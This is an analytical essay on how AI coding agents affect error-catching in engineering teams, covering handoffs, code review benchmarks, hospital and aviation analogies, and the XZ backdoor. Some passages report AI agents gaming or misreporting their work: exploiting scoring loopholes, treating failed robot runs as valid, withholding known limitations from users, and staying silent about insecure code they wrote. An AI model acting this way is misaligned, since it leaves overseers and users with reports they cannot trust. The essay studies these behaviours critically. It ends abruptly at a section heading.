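Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) describes how the team that builds Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to take questions about a piece of code to the person who had written it. The team's norm is now "ask Claude, not the author". Claude helps with every change, so knowing who made a change is less useful than it was, because that person may never have worked out the reason for a line and so can't explain it.

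The evidence from outside Anthropic is thinner. In *Coding too fast to collaborate*, Loy argues that conversations with coding agents are gradually replacing all the ways engineers discuss technical design, from whiteboard sessions to chat threads. He expects teams to work faster in the short term but to know less collectively. He is arguing as a practitioner and gives no measurements.

A good reply to this worry is that many of the questions people now ask AI would never have reached a colleague, and each one is a chance to find a mistake. Claude is available at midnight, doesn't lose its place when interrupted, and doesn't think less of a person for asking something basic. One Anthropic employee appreciated not having to feel bad about taking a colleague's time. In the study by Ko and colleagues, developers put off or abandoned 19 of 31 attempts to find out what code had caused a program's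 state. They worked on these questions mostly with debuggers, so if an agent takes them over, developers lose few conversations with colleagues and get more of the questions answered.

Whether colleagues get fewer questions depends on how much the total has grown. If someone sends 80% of their questions to Claude, they must ask five times as many in total for colleagues to get as many as before. At 90%, they must ask ten times as many. The employee who gave those percentages reported asking "way more" questions, which is too vague to show whether the increase was that large, and Anthropic did not count the questions.

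The kinds of question matter as well as the number. An agent is well suited to questions whose answers are in the code. It can work out part of what a change will affect, for example, by tracing every place that uses a function. It is less well suited to the rest of that question, which developers at Microsoft almost always took to a person. And when a developer asks Claude instead of the team historian, the historian doesn't learn that somebody is about to change the timeout, even if Claude's answer is perfect.

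Engineers can make up for this by saving the right questions for people. One engineer at Anthropic said Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but the last 20% was crucial and they still talked to their teammates about it. This works when the engineer can tell which questions belong in the 20%. A developer who only wants to know which file holds the timeout would reasonably ask Claude, and would get the right file.

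## Handoffs and code review

A developer can choose not to consult colleagues, but someone who takes over a piece of work has less choice, because they have to understand it before they can do their own part.

### How a handoff catches errors

The sender knows what the work is meant to do, but the receiver can only infer this from the work and any description that comes with it. The receiver can then compare that intention with what the work does. If the two don't match, the work may be wrong, the receiver may have misunderstood it, or the sender may never have decided what the work should do in that case. The receiver often can't tell which, and has to ask the sender.

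Suppose the developer skips the lunchtime conversation and submits the 5-second timeout. The reviewer wonders what happens when a bank replies after six seconds, and sees that the program will already have sent the payment again. The tester makes the stand-in for the bank reply late, and finds that no document says what the result should be. The operator, who will run the new version and get the call when it breaks, wants to know how many payments will hit the new limit on a busy day, so they check the month-end figures and find the slow bank.

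The reviewer, tester and operator need different things from a code change, so one may notice an error another missed. But a reviewer in a hurry will approve a tidy one-line edit, and a tester may just run the existing tests. A handoff catches few errors if the receiver can do their part without understanding the work, knows nothing that the sender didn't, or can't reach the sender.

Handoffs also cause errors. Descriptions leave things out, and receivers misread them or fill the gaps with wrong guesses. Removing a handoff prevents these errors but also removes a chance to catch others, so the result can be better or worse.

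Now suppose one agent does everything. It changes the 30 to a 5 and writes a test in which the bank takes six seconds. It decides the program should send the payment again, because the existing code does that. Then it writes the release notes and sets an alarm. The agent never has to work out what someone else intended, because its earlier reasoning is still in its context, along with any wrong assumption it started from.

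A company could instead give each role to a separate copy of the model that hasn't seen the author's reasoning. This restores a kind of handoff. The reviewing copy has to work out what the edit is for, and it may well ask about late replies. But copies of one model are likely to fill a gap with the same guess and so miss the same errors, and none of them remembers the slow bank. Adding handoffs between agents can also increase errors, as it did in Destefanis and Aste's invoice task.

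### Order entry in hospitals

Hospitals removed a similar handoff when they computerised prescriptions. Previously, a doctor wrote an order by hand and a nurse or clerk copied it into other records, which gave a second person a reason to read every dose. With computerised order entry, the doctor types the order and the system passes it on. This removes copying errors, but it also removes the copier's chance to notice a mistake in the doctor's order.

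Kazemi, Fors and colleagues (2010), in *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, compared two ways of dividing this work in a 17-bed ward for newborn babies in Hamadan, Iran. For two months, doctors typed the orders and nurses checked and countersigned them. In a later two-month period, doctors wrote orders on paper, nurses typed them, and the doctors checked and countersigned. In both periods, the computer warned doctors about wrong doses or frequencies of antibiotics and anticonvulsants, either as they typed or, when nurses typed, as they countersigned. The researchers compared the paper and electronic records of 158 babies to find which errors had reached them.

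| | Doctors typed | Nurses typed |
|---|---|---|
| Medications ordered | 2,357 | 2,297 |
| Warnings shown to doctors | 312 | 339 |
| Warnings that doctors followed | 44% | 68% |
| Errors stopped by a warning, per 100 medications | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Errors stopped by staff, per 100 medications | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Errors that reached patients, per 100 medications | 12.8 | 7.6 |

Errors reaching patients fell by 40% when nurses did the typing, but the handoff may not explain the drop. If nurses had been correcting many doses as they typed, doctors would have seen fewer warnings, but they saw slightly more. Staff stopped 12 errors in one period and 11 in the other. From the published counts, I calculate that they stopped about 5% of the prescribing errors left after the warnings when doctors typed, and 9% when nurses did.

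Most of the improvement came from the doctors, who followed far more of the warnings once they no longer had to type. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that data entry had frustrated and distracted the doctors, and that rereading their own orders before signing may also have helped.

Both arrangements involved two people, so the study can't show what happens when nobody else handles the order. There was no control group, and by the later period the doctors had more experience and perhaps more trust in the system. The researchers describe Iranian hospitals as very hierarchical, with nurses at the bottom, so nurses may have hesitated to question a dose. Given these limits, the study gives little sign that people who handled someone else's prescription caught many of its errors.

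Order entry also changed how pharmacists and doctors worked together. Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, held focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 doctors at two English hospitals. On paper charts, pharmacists had fixed small problems by hand, such as a missing time of day. They couldn't do this in the computer system, so they had to contact the doctor.

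The system also proposed standard doses, which doctors sometimes accepted without meaning to. When a pharmacist queried an odd dose, the doctor now looking after the patient often couldn't tell whether a colleague had chosen it deliberately. One doctor described thinking that "maybe this prescribing error was on purpose". Doctors covering a ward at night tended to leave such prescriptions alone, in case there was a good reason for them.

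Reviewers of agent-written code face a similar difficulty. A receiver normally infers what the sender intended by assuming that somebody chose everything in the work. That assumption is unsafe once software fills in some of the values. A value of 5 in a pull request might be the developer's considered decision or a reasonable-looking number that the agent filled in.

Written messages made up for only part of the lost contact. At one of the two hospitals, pharmacists could attach a message to a prescription, but it wasn't addressed to anyone in particular. *Pharmacist-Physician Communications in a Highly Computerised Hospital* (Pontefract, Hodson and colleagues, 2016) analysed 34,506 of these messages from 2012. Staff marked 46.6% of them as dealt with. Of the 9,991 requests whose outcome the researchers could check, 35.8% led to the change the pharmacist wanted. There are no matching figures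 for handwritten notes, which may have done no better. Focus group participants liked the messages because they reduced interruptions.

*Lessons learned from implementation of computerized provider order entry* (Simon, Keohane and colleagues, 2013) quotes a nurse in Massachusetts who considered order entry a big benefit for patient safety. But the nurse also said that doctors no longer had to speak to nurses, so urgent orders could sit unseen while nurses were away from the computer.

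Order entry seems to have reduced errors overall. *Impact of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)*, a review of studies on cancer drugs, pooled eight of them and found 81% fewer medication errors after hospitals introduced order entry. The results varied enormously between studies, and one study found an increase. According to the 2018 paper on the English hospitals, the benefits are thought to come mainly from the automated advice that accompanies order entry. Hospitals may therefore have replaced a human check that caught few errors with an automated one that caught many. Whether software companies can benefit in the same way depends on how much human reviewers catch and how good the automated reviewers are.

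### What code review caught before AI

Code review is a handoff that many software companies require, largely to find defects. Most review comments, however, are not about defects.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) summarises 2013 research at Microsoft in which most review comments were style corrections, minor improvements or questions about intent. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites an older study in which 77% of the issues that reviewers found concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, and only 23% concerned whether it worked correctly. Reviews may still prevent defects, since projects with more people taking part in reviews tend to have fewer defects after release, according to research cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026).

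The questions about intent are the receiver trying to rebuild what the author meant, and they can lead to informal catches.

Reviews also teach people things they can use later. Authors learn from the comments, and reviewers learn how the code works and what is about to change. The colleague at lunch may know about the slow bank only because they once reviewed the code that deals with it. If reviews stop, people will catch fewer errors in some later conversations, even if they talk as much as before.

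### The case for ending human review

Monperrus argues that companies should stop requiring people to review most changes. The argument has three premises:

1. Agents can serve every purpose of review faster and more cheaply than people. The purposes are to find defects, enforce style, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of what is changing.
2. Having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end. People can't spot subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve code because it looks right and passes its tests. The queue also grows as agents write faster.
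3. Human review now costs more than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it and changes often wait more than a day, while people find less and less that agents have missed.

Monperrus concludes that an independent agent should review the code, with people stepping in when the agent is unsure or the risk is high. The paper draws on existing studies and contains no new data.

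The premise that agents can serve each purpose of code review is easiest to accept for style, which automated tools were already checking, and weakest for team awareness. Monperrus lists team awareness as a purpose, but the section meant to support the premise covers security instead. It doesn't explain how colleagues would learn that the timeout is about to change when one agent approves another's work.

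Monperrus proposes that agents pass on knowledge by writing explanations when they merge a change. These could be clearer than a busy colleague's comments, but they only include information the agent has. They don't help a colleague who remembers the slow bank tell the author about it. Monperrus calls the loss of informal two-way conversation a "genuine risk" and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

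Monperrus would also keep human review for changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The timeout change is one of these, but it looks routine to anyone who hasn't heard about the slow bank, so it would probably go to the agent.

### How many bugs review agents find

Yang and colleagues tested how well agents find bugs from real projects. Half of their 1,000 open-source tasks used bugs that a human reviewer had pointed out before the change was merged. For the other half, they traced bugs reported later back to the pull requests that introduced them. They also made 800 tasks from two very large private codebases at one company.

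In each task, the agent gets the code as it was at the time, with the pull request's title and description. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any finding matches the known bug. The table shows how often the bug was among an agent's top five findings in the open-source tasks.

| Model | Bugs that reviewers caught before merging | Bugs that people found after merging |
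|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. Newer models probably do better. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that had got past whatever human review the changes received, which is good evidence for Monperrus's view. But it missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so a company that replaced its reviewers with this agent would let some of those bugs through, even though it would catch many others that it used to miss.

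Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1%. The 50% reflects the benchmark's design rather than a measured catch rate, because half the tasks were built from bugs that reviewers had caught. The combined figure is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that the best agent caught. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody ever noticed. It therefore can't show whether agents are better reviewers than people, but it shows that agents and people miss different bugs.

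It also doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, but the scoring only checks for the one known bug. The other findings may be real problems or mistakes, and someone has to check them.

Agents did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on pull requests that were themselves bug fixes. They also had more trouble with bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. In private code, only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and performance dropped by up to 25.5%. The difference in visibility explains about a fifth of the drop. Another reason could be that the models had seen some of the open-source code, or even the fixes, during training.

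Across six leading models, the agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and seldom ran the code.

The models sometimes treated what an author had written about the code as evidence that the code was correct. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the description and a code comment both stated what a certain condition was meant to do. The condition didn't do it, but every model approved the change, even though the stated intention should have made the mismatch easier to spot.

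The benchmark is weak evidence about whether agents catch errors like the shortened timeout. The researchers checked a sample of 40 bugs and counted 37 as valid. A bug was valid only if a reviewer could have found it from the available context. A bug that could be caught only from one colleague's memory wouldn't qualify, so an agent could score 100% on the benchmark and still approve the 5-second limit.

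The results on cost favour Monperrus more clearly. An Opus 5 review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, that would pay for less than two minutes of human review. Whether human review is still worth paying for depends on the value of the extra bugs it catches. In the benchmark, people added about 10 bugs per 100 to what the agent found. This would be a poor return on a minor website feature but possibly a very good one on a payment system.

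### People who start from an AI's review

Many companies are likely to keep their human reviewers and give them an AI's comments to work from. Tufano and colleagues tested this arrangement with 29 developers, who did 72 reviews of small programs that the researchers had planted problems in. In a third of the reviews, the developer started from scratch. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4. In the rest, they started from a list of every planted problem, which the researchers told them an AI had written.

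Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems whether they worked alone or started from a GPT-4 review. Those reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers added little to them. Developers reported more problems in total with GPT-4's help, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

The AI's comments also affected where people looked. Developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines between them, while those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371. Starting from an AI review didn't save time, even when its list of issues was complete, because developers still had to check each comment against the code.

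GPT-4 is far behind current models, and the longest program had only 528 lines. A reviewer today would start with a much better list and probably finish with a better one, since developers who received the complete list usually kept everything on it. Reviewers' narrower attention may be harder to fix. A reviewer checking an AI's comments has less reason to ask what the author was trying to do, and a comment about a variable name won't remind anyone of the slow bank.

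The experiment partly supports Monperrus, since people who went through an AI's findings added little of their own. But that may only be because they saw the findings too early. Tufano and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the AI's comments after they have submitted their own, which would preserve their independent reading of the code.

### What reviewers want from AI-authored pull requests

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. Of these, 77.8% said the number of pull requests to review had increased since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. AI-generated code may also take more discussion to review. The paper cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

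Respondents also said they trusted AI-authored changes less. They rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests. When the change tidied up code without altering what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept it from a person and 19.7% from an AI. For documentation changes, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation.

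Many of their reasons concerned the handoff. Of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer about how communication had changed, 37.9% described having to reconstruct missing intent or context. One said that with a human submission "it is easy to infer the thought process". If a person's pull request doesn't mention late replies, the reviewer may suspect that the author never considered them. An agent can write a polished description whether or not anyone has considered late replies, so the reviewer gets fewer clues about what to question.

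Reviewers responded by asking for a person who could answer for the change. Before starting a detailed review, 41.8% wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code. If the AI-written description was vague or generic, 64.9% of reviewers were more likely to postpone or skip the review. About a quarter of those who gave substantive answers said communication changed little or improved when a trusted person took responsibility for the AI's work and supplied the context.

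A named person can answer questions about a change only if they understand it, and the developer who asked for the 5-second limit may not know why the agent decided that the program should resend a late payment.

Reviews of AI-authored code may also teach people less. In the same set of answers, 27.7% described a shift from mentoring to a more direct, businesslike tone. Reviewers have little reason to explain a principle at length to someone who will only paste the comment into an agent, but the explanation might have helped that person recognise a similar error in a colleague's work later.

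### How the effects could build up

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tried to work out what causes these changes. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, and used language models to label the main points in a sample of 3,100. They then used these labels to build a model, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. The model describes what practitioners believe, and the researchers have not tested whether it is right.

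In this model, when the intent behind the code is missing, review is less effective even if the reviewer tries hard, because the reviewer has nothing to judge the code against. Reviewing also becomes slower and less motivating. Reviewers read less carefully when they have a heavy workload or the code looks polished, and more carefully when they are suspicious of AI code. Practitioners disagree about whether fully automated review makes code better or worse.

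The model also contains a feedback loop. People who review carelessly learn less about the code, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change. Careful review spreads knowledge through the team, and automated review reduces that effect. If this is correct, a company that ends human review might notice no harm at first, because its developers still remember what they learned from past reviews. The loss would show up later, as people forget or leave and nobody else learns about the slow bank.

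So far, public projects on GitHub seem to be keeping human review. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged pull requests written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests. These figures don't measure how carefully people read the pull requests, and the researchers cite another study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

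Agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. That developer was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

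## Anomalies noticed in passing

People also catch errors without a question or a handoff, when someone doing one task notices a sign of trouble in another. One example is the engineer who opens a graph for an unrelated reason and sees the slow month-end confirmations.

Four things have to go right before this can stop the 5-second timeout. First, the engineer has to see the sign, so the graph must show it and the engineer must open the graph. Second, they have to find it odd, which takes some idea of what is normal. Third, they have to judge it worth pursuing, even though they opened the graph for another reason. Fourth, they have to speak up, because a private suspicion doesn't help the developer changing the timeout. If any of these fails, usually nobody learns there was a sign.

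### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. In March 2024 Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database, found that it contained a backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get into a computer. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that a failed remote login took 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 seconds without it.

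Freund, posting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, explained that he noticed the problem while timing small pieces of code, not while logging in. He was replying to a reader of the news site LWN who thought somebody had found logging in annoyingly slow. He wanted the machine to be quiet so that other programs wouldn't disturb his measurements, but the processes that handle remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts had wrong usernames and failed immediately. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, traced the usage to XZ's library but couldn't identify the function responsible. Then he remembered an odd complaint from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, during his automated tests of PostgreSQL a few weeks earlier. He wrote that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences."

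Freund saw the sign only because he happened to be benchmarking. He found it odd because he knew that rejecting a wrong username should take almost no processing. He pursued it partly because it was interfering with his benchmarking. He then reported what he had found, first to Debian, whose version of Linux he was running, and later to the public.

In the same case, Freund didn't pursue the Valgrind complaint when he first saw it. The account that had added the backdoor openly discussed "fixes" for the errors on several mailing lists, and a memory error with a fix on the way doesn't look worth an afternoon's investigation.

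Code review would have had trouble finding the backdoor. The line that activated it was in the downloadable packages but not in the repository that reviewers read. Most of the rest was hidden in two files that looked like test data.

This case shows that a passing observation can catch a very serious problem that formal checks missed, but not how often people miss such signs. Working out a catch rate would require a count of similar signs that people saw and ignored, and nobody keeps one. A missed sign becomes known only if the problem is discovered some other way, and by then few people remember what they saw. Other people were running the two affected versions, mostly on pre-release systems, and some of them probably had the same slow logins and carried on working. Freund himself would not have noticed the problem if he had scheduled his benchmarks for another month.

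### Control rooms and radio calls

Automation can unintentionally remove people's chances to notice anomalies in passing. Shaw visited a chemical company that had just installed a central control room, where operators could monitor data from all over the plant. It gave them less control than the company expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating problems from things they sensed as they walked around, such as a new smell, a change in a sound or a whiff of oil. Nobody had listed these cues among the plant's instruments, so the control room's designers had no reason to replace them. At the time of the visit, the company was looking for a way to have both the central monitoring and the cues. This is an anecdote, and Shaw doesn't report whether more problems went unnoticed.

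Researchers measured a similar loss in aviation. Pilots on the same radio frequency hear everything that air traffic control and other crews say to each other, which they call the "party line". Data link replaces some of these calls with text messages to a single aircraft. This reduces radio congestion and mishearing, but a crew can no longer overhear that the aircraft ahead has run into trouble.

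Pilots considered the overheard calls very valuable. *Preliminary Analysis of Pilot Ratings of "Party Line" Information Importance* (Pritchett and Hansman) describes a survey sent to 4,375 American pilots, about 16% of whom replied. Respondents rated different kinds of overheard information from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). 42% of all ratings were 5 and another 28% were 4, according to *'Party Line' Information Use Studies and Implications for ATC Datalink Communications* (Hansman, Pritchett and Midkiff, 1995). Ratings were highest close to the airport. Pilots who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

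The researchers also tested what crews did with the information. Seven crews flew a full simulated flight at a NASA research centre, with nine events scripted into the background radio calls. The table shows how many crews responded in each way. Three of the rows cover only six crews.

| What the crew could overhear | Unaware | Aware, no action | Acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft ahead reports windshear on final approach | 0 | 0 | 6 |
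| Other aircraft in the holding pattern get longer delays | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Aircraft ahead report turbulence | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Another aircraft doesn't acknowledge an order to stop at a taxiway crossing | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| An aircraft is still on the crew's landing runway | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Control warns a crossing aircraft about the crew's aircraft | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Controller forgets to turn the crew's aircraft towards the airport | 1 | 5 | 0 |
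| A light aircraft is heading for the crew's holding area | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| An aircraft is crossing the runway before the crew's take-off | 6 | 0 | 0 |

All the crews could hear the calls, but they missed the last two events because they were busy, according to Hansman and colleagues. Most pilots in the survey had rated an aircraft crossing the runway as critical, yet none of the six crews noticed it. How much people value a source of information is therefore a poor guide to how much they catch with it, so how much engineers say they miss overhearing their colleagues may not show how much they caught that way.

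People also didn't always act on what they noticed. All seven crews knew that an aircraft was on their landing runway, but none acted on the overheard information alone. Hansman and colleagues suggest that pilots were reluctant to imply that a controller had made a mistake, and that misreading the situation could have had serious consequences. The simulator lacked the traffic display that would have let crews check what they had heard. The crews did become more watchful, which the table doesn't show. They acted most readily on information about weather and delays, where the workload was low and they could decide for themselves.

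Hansman and colleagues thought cockpit displays might do better than the radio, since a display can store information until the pilot has time for it. They mentioned one unfinished study in which pilots used a traffic display to anticipate collisions while landing on parallel runways. But they wrote that "Little is known about these display effects", so their work leaves open whether a display can replace what crews overheard.

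### What agents are exposed to

A coding agent can't notice smells or background chatter. It sees the text its commands return, most of which it asked for. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 published runs by two openly available models. Depending on the model and the agent program, the median command returned 118 to 286 tokens (words or parts of words), and the median run lasted 60 to 134 turns. An agent therefore reads a lot of text in small pieces, each chosen for the task.

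Some agent programs then remove part of the output. A template in *SWE-Pruner* (2026) keeps the first and last 5,000 characters of any output longer than 10,000. The agent sees how much is missing and can save the full output to a file and search it, but only if it has a reason to. *Squeez* (Kovács, 2026) uses a small model to pass on only the lines of each output that are relevant to the agent's current query. If the agent working on the timeout asks why a test failed, the model could cut a warning about slow confirmations further down in the output.

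The saving from shorter outputs may not be worth it. In Kumar's data, the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the cost of a run, while the average size of the outputs accounted for only 4%.

Agents can also miss delays, because a language model "observes tokens, not elapsed time" (*Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, 2026). A person waiting for a login can notice an extra half second, but an agent gets the same text either way unless some program prints the duration. Even printing it may not be enough. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that when agents were given explicit information about time, their decisions about when to use a tool still didn't match what people preferred.

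This matters less for the XZ case than it seems to, because Freund first noticed a processor figure on a screen and then remembered an error message, and an agent can read both. An agent preparing the same machine for the same benchmark might well have listed the busy processes, but it is less certain that it would have tried to find out why they were busy.

### What agents do with an unexpected sign

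In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to something useful that they weren't looking for. They planted a complete solution to each task in the agent's working environment, for example in a file called "solution.sh". They counted how often agents came across the solution and how often they opened or used it.

| Type of task | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used or opened it |
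|---|---|---|
| Work in a command-line terminal | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Fixing bugs in real projects | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday tasks in simulated apps | over 90% | under 7% |

In the app tasks, according to the help text, one command "returns the complete solution to this task". This description appeared in 97.5% of one model's runs, and the model used the command in 0.5% of all its runs.

The agents' setup made a difference. With more reasoning, one model's rate of using the solution in the terminal tasks rose from 11% to 37%. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool improved their results on the bug-fixing tasks but made them less likely to look at the planted file. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor go straight to editing, while those without one have to look around first. If so, better tools can improve the work while reducing incidental noticing, much as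 the control room did.

The experiment is limited as evidence about hazards. A planted answer helps the agent, unlike a hazard, and an agent might ignore it because using it looks like cheating. The models were also well short of the best available, and all are now older. Stronger models may be considerably more likely to investigate what they notice.

*Agon* (2026) gives a more worrying example, in which an automated research system trained a simulated robot. The robot never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, yet every attempt was recorded as completing normally. Videos showed its grippers closing on empty air, which a person would have seen at once, but the system treated them as evidence that the run was valid. The paper describes one system's failures rather than a controlled test, but in this case the system had the evidence it needed and lacked any standard for what a normal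 result should look like.

People also miss anomalies when they concentrate on something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report an image of a gorilla inserted into the scan, even though many had looked straight at it.

### Whether agents mention problems outside their task

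Shin tested whether a narrow task has a similar effect on language models. Each of 64 written radiology cases described a lung nodule and an unrelated danger, such as air trapped in the chest, which can kill the patient. Four models mentioned the danger almost every time when told to report all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule.

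This comparison separates speaking up from the earlier steps, because the same model could clearly recognise the danger in the same text. Shin then tried three stronger models on 24 cases. GPT-5 gave few usable answers to the narrow request and never mentioned the danger in them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely mentioned it. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and still did so in 96% when the instructions explicitly forbade it. A model given a narrow task can therefore still mention other problems, and whether it does seems to depend on how the developer trained it.

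None of those cases involved code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant recent test of coding agents in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the task and insecure in the other. Agents read the similar code and copied its flaws. Across five models, the share of secure results was on average 35 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

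Sun and colleagues then asked three of the models to review the insecure code they had just written. The models identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. But agents seldom gave an unprompted warning in their final message. Claude Opus 5.5 gave one for 11.8% of its insecure results, Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 for none.

Some of the agents' silence is probably a failure to notice flaws rather than a decision to hide them, since a request to look for bugs may lead a model to examine code it hadn't examined before. The warnings also concern the agent's new code. Sun and colleagues didn't count how often agents mentioned the old flaw next to it, which would be closer to an anomaly noticed in passing. The experiment had no human comparison, and a person who copied the same pattern might also have missed the flaw.

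Other research has found agents keeping relevant information to themselves. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), agents had a saved memory that conflicted with their written procedures. In 89% of 1,383 runs, they neither mentioned the conflict nor stopped to ask about it. One reason was that models almost never wrote any text when they responded by running a tool, so they had no place to mention the conflict. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a shopping agent that had a separate place for private reasoning. The agent noted there that the system could only cancel a whole order, but didn't tell the customer. When it had no separate place to reason, it did tell the customer.

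Instructions can discourage reporting too. In a published copy of the instructions OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 in Codex, its coding agent, the model must not try to fix unrelated bugs: "It is not your responsibility to fix them." It "may mention them" in its final message, but for a very small change that message should be no more than two to five sentences. Both rules are reasonable, because unrelated fixes make a change harder to review and developers don't want a long message about a small edit. But they make mentioning an unrelated bug optional, and after a very small change, any mention has to fit in the same few sentences as the description of the work.

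Agents sometimes report problems that nobody asked about. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes research agents that found mistakes in their operator's setup. Two reported that a program for checking their results crashed because nobody had filled in its placeholders. Another noticed that two of the test files were identical. The crash interfered with the agents' work, much as the busy login processes interfered with Freund's, but the identical files did not.

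There are few tests of whether coding agents mention problems outside their task, and most of them measure something related instead. Their results consistently show that a model's ability to recognise a problem poorly predicts whether it will mention it, and that models differ a lot.

One remedy is to make reporting anomalies part of the job. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), agents playing through a quest have a separate tool for noting any problem they see on the way, and another model checks each note against the game's code. This makes noticing problems a formal check required by a procedure, and it creates a record people can use to find out how many notes were right.

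### Whether anyone reads the reports

Reporting an anomaly doesn't help if nobody reads the report. In two of the four cases in *Infinity Machine* where agents exploited a loophole in the scoring, the agents had described the loophole in their own reports, but the operator found it later, in the scores. The account concludes that "Reading the notebooks is a cheap detector."

Someone who does read the reports will still miss a lot. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares how many questions about a run can be answered from the agent's reports and how many from the full record of what it did. The questions concern things like failed attempts, workarounds and departures from the original request. Of the questions that two other models judged useful to a supervisor, the share that could be answered was about 35 percentage points lower with the reports than with the full record. The agents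 could often answer such questions when asked, but a supervisor who had only the report would have no reason to ask.

These findings concern what reports contain, but there is hardly any evidence on how often engineers read the reports or act on a stray remark at the end. The aviation results are a reason for caution, because crews who had clearly noticed a problem often took no action. An engineer who directs many agents receives many reports, and people are poor at staying alert when nearly all the reports are routine. More warnings could make this worse. In Shin's experiment, a second model that looked for omissions recovered every danger the first had left out, but it also raised a false alert in 12% of cases with no hidden danger.

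### When agents look on purpose

Agents can read far more than people can, which is a large advantage. No company would pay an engineer to read through a year of payment logs in case something looked strange, but an agent can do it overnight. Flaws that people miss for years are often plainly visible in code or logs that nobody has had time to reread.

In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes using Codex in this way to find bugs in open-source projects that people had already audited heavily, including Rust, curl and zlib. This fits the code review benchmark by Yang and colleagues, in which the best agent found most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed.

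Trail of Bits told its agents what to look for. The most useful aid was a file that described what would count as a valid bug in the project, but not how to find one. It gave the agents some of the background that a person uses to recognise something as odd.

Agents also did better with a single aim. When the engineers asked for both bugs and broad coverage of the code, the agent did one much better than the other. While auditing zlib, Codex kept returning to the part of the code it had found first. If two related aims interfere with each other this much, even a capable agent may be poor at noticing unrelated problems while it fixes a bug. A separate agent with only the job of looking for them might do better, as Shin's second model did.

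Such an agent could probably have found the XZ backdoor, since comparing the downloaded packages with the repository would have revealed the extra line. But somebody would have had to ask for that comparison, and in early 2024 few people had a reason to suspect a compression library. Freund didn't either until he saw its effect on his benchmark.

The slow bank is easier to detect because its late confirmations appear in the payment logs every month, but the agent that changes the 30 to a 5 has no reason to open those logs.

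## The engineer who remains as supervisor

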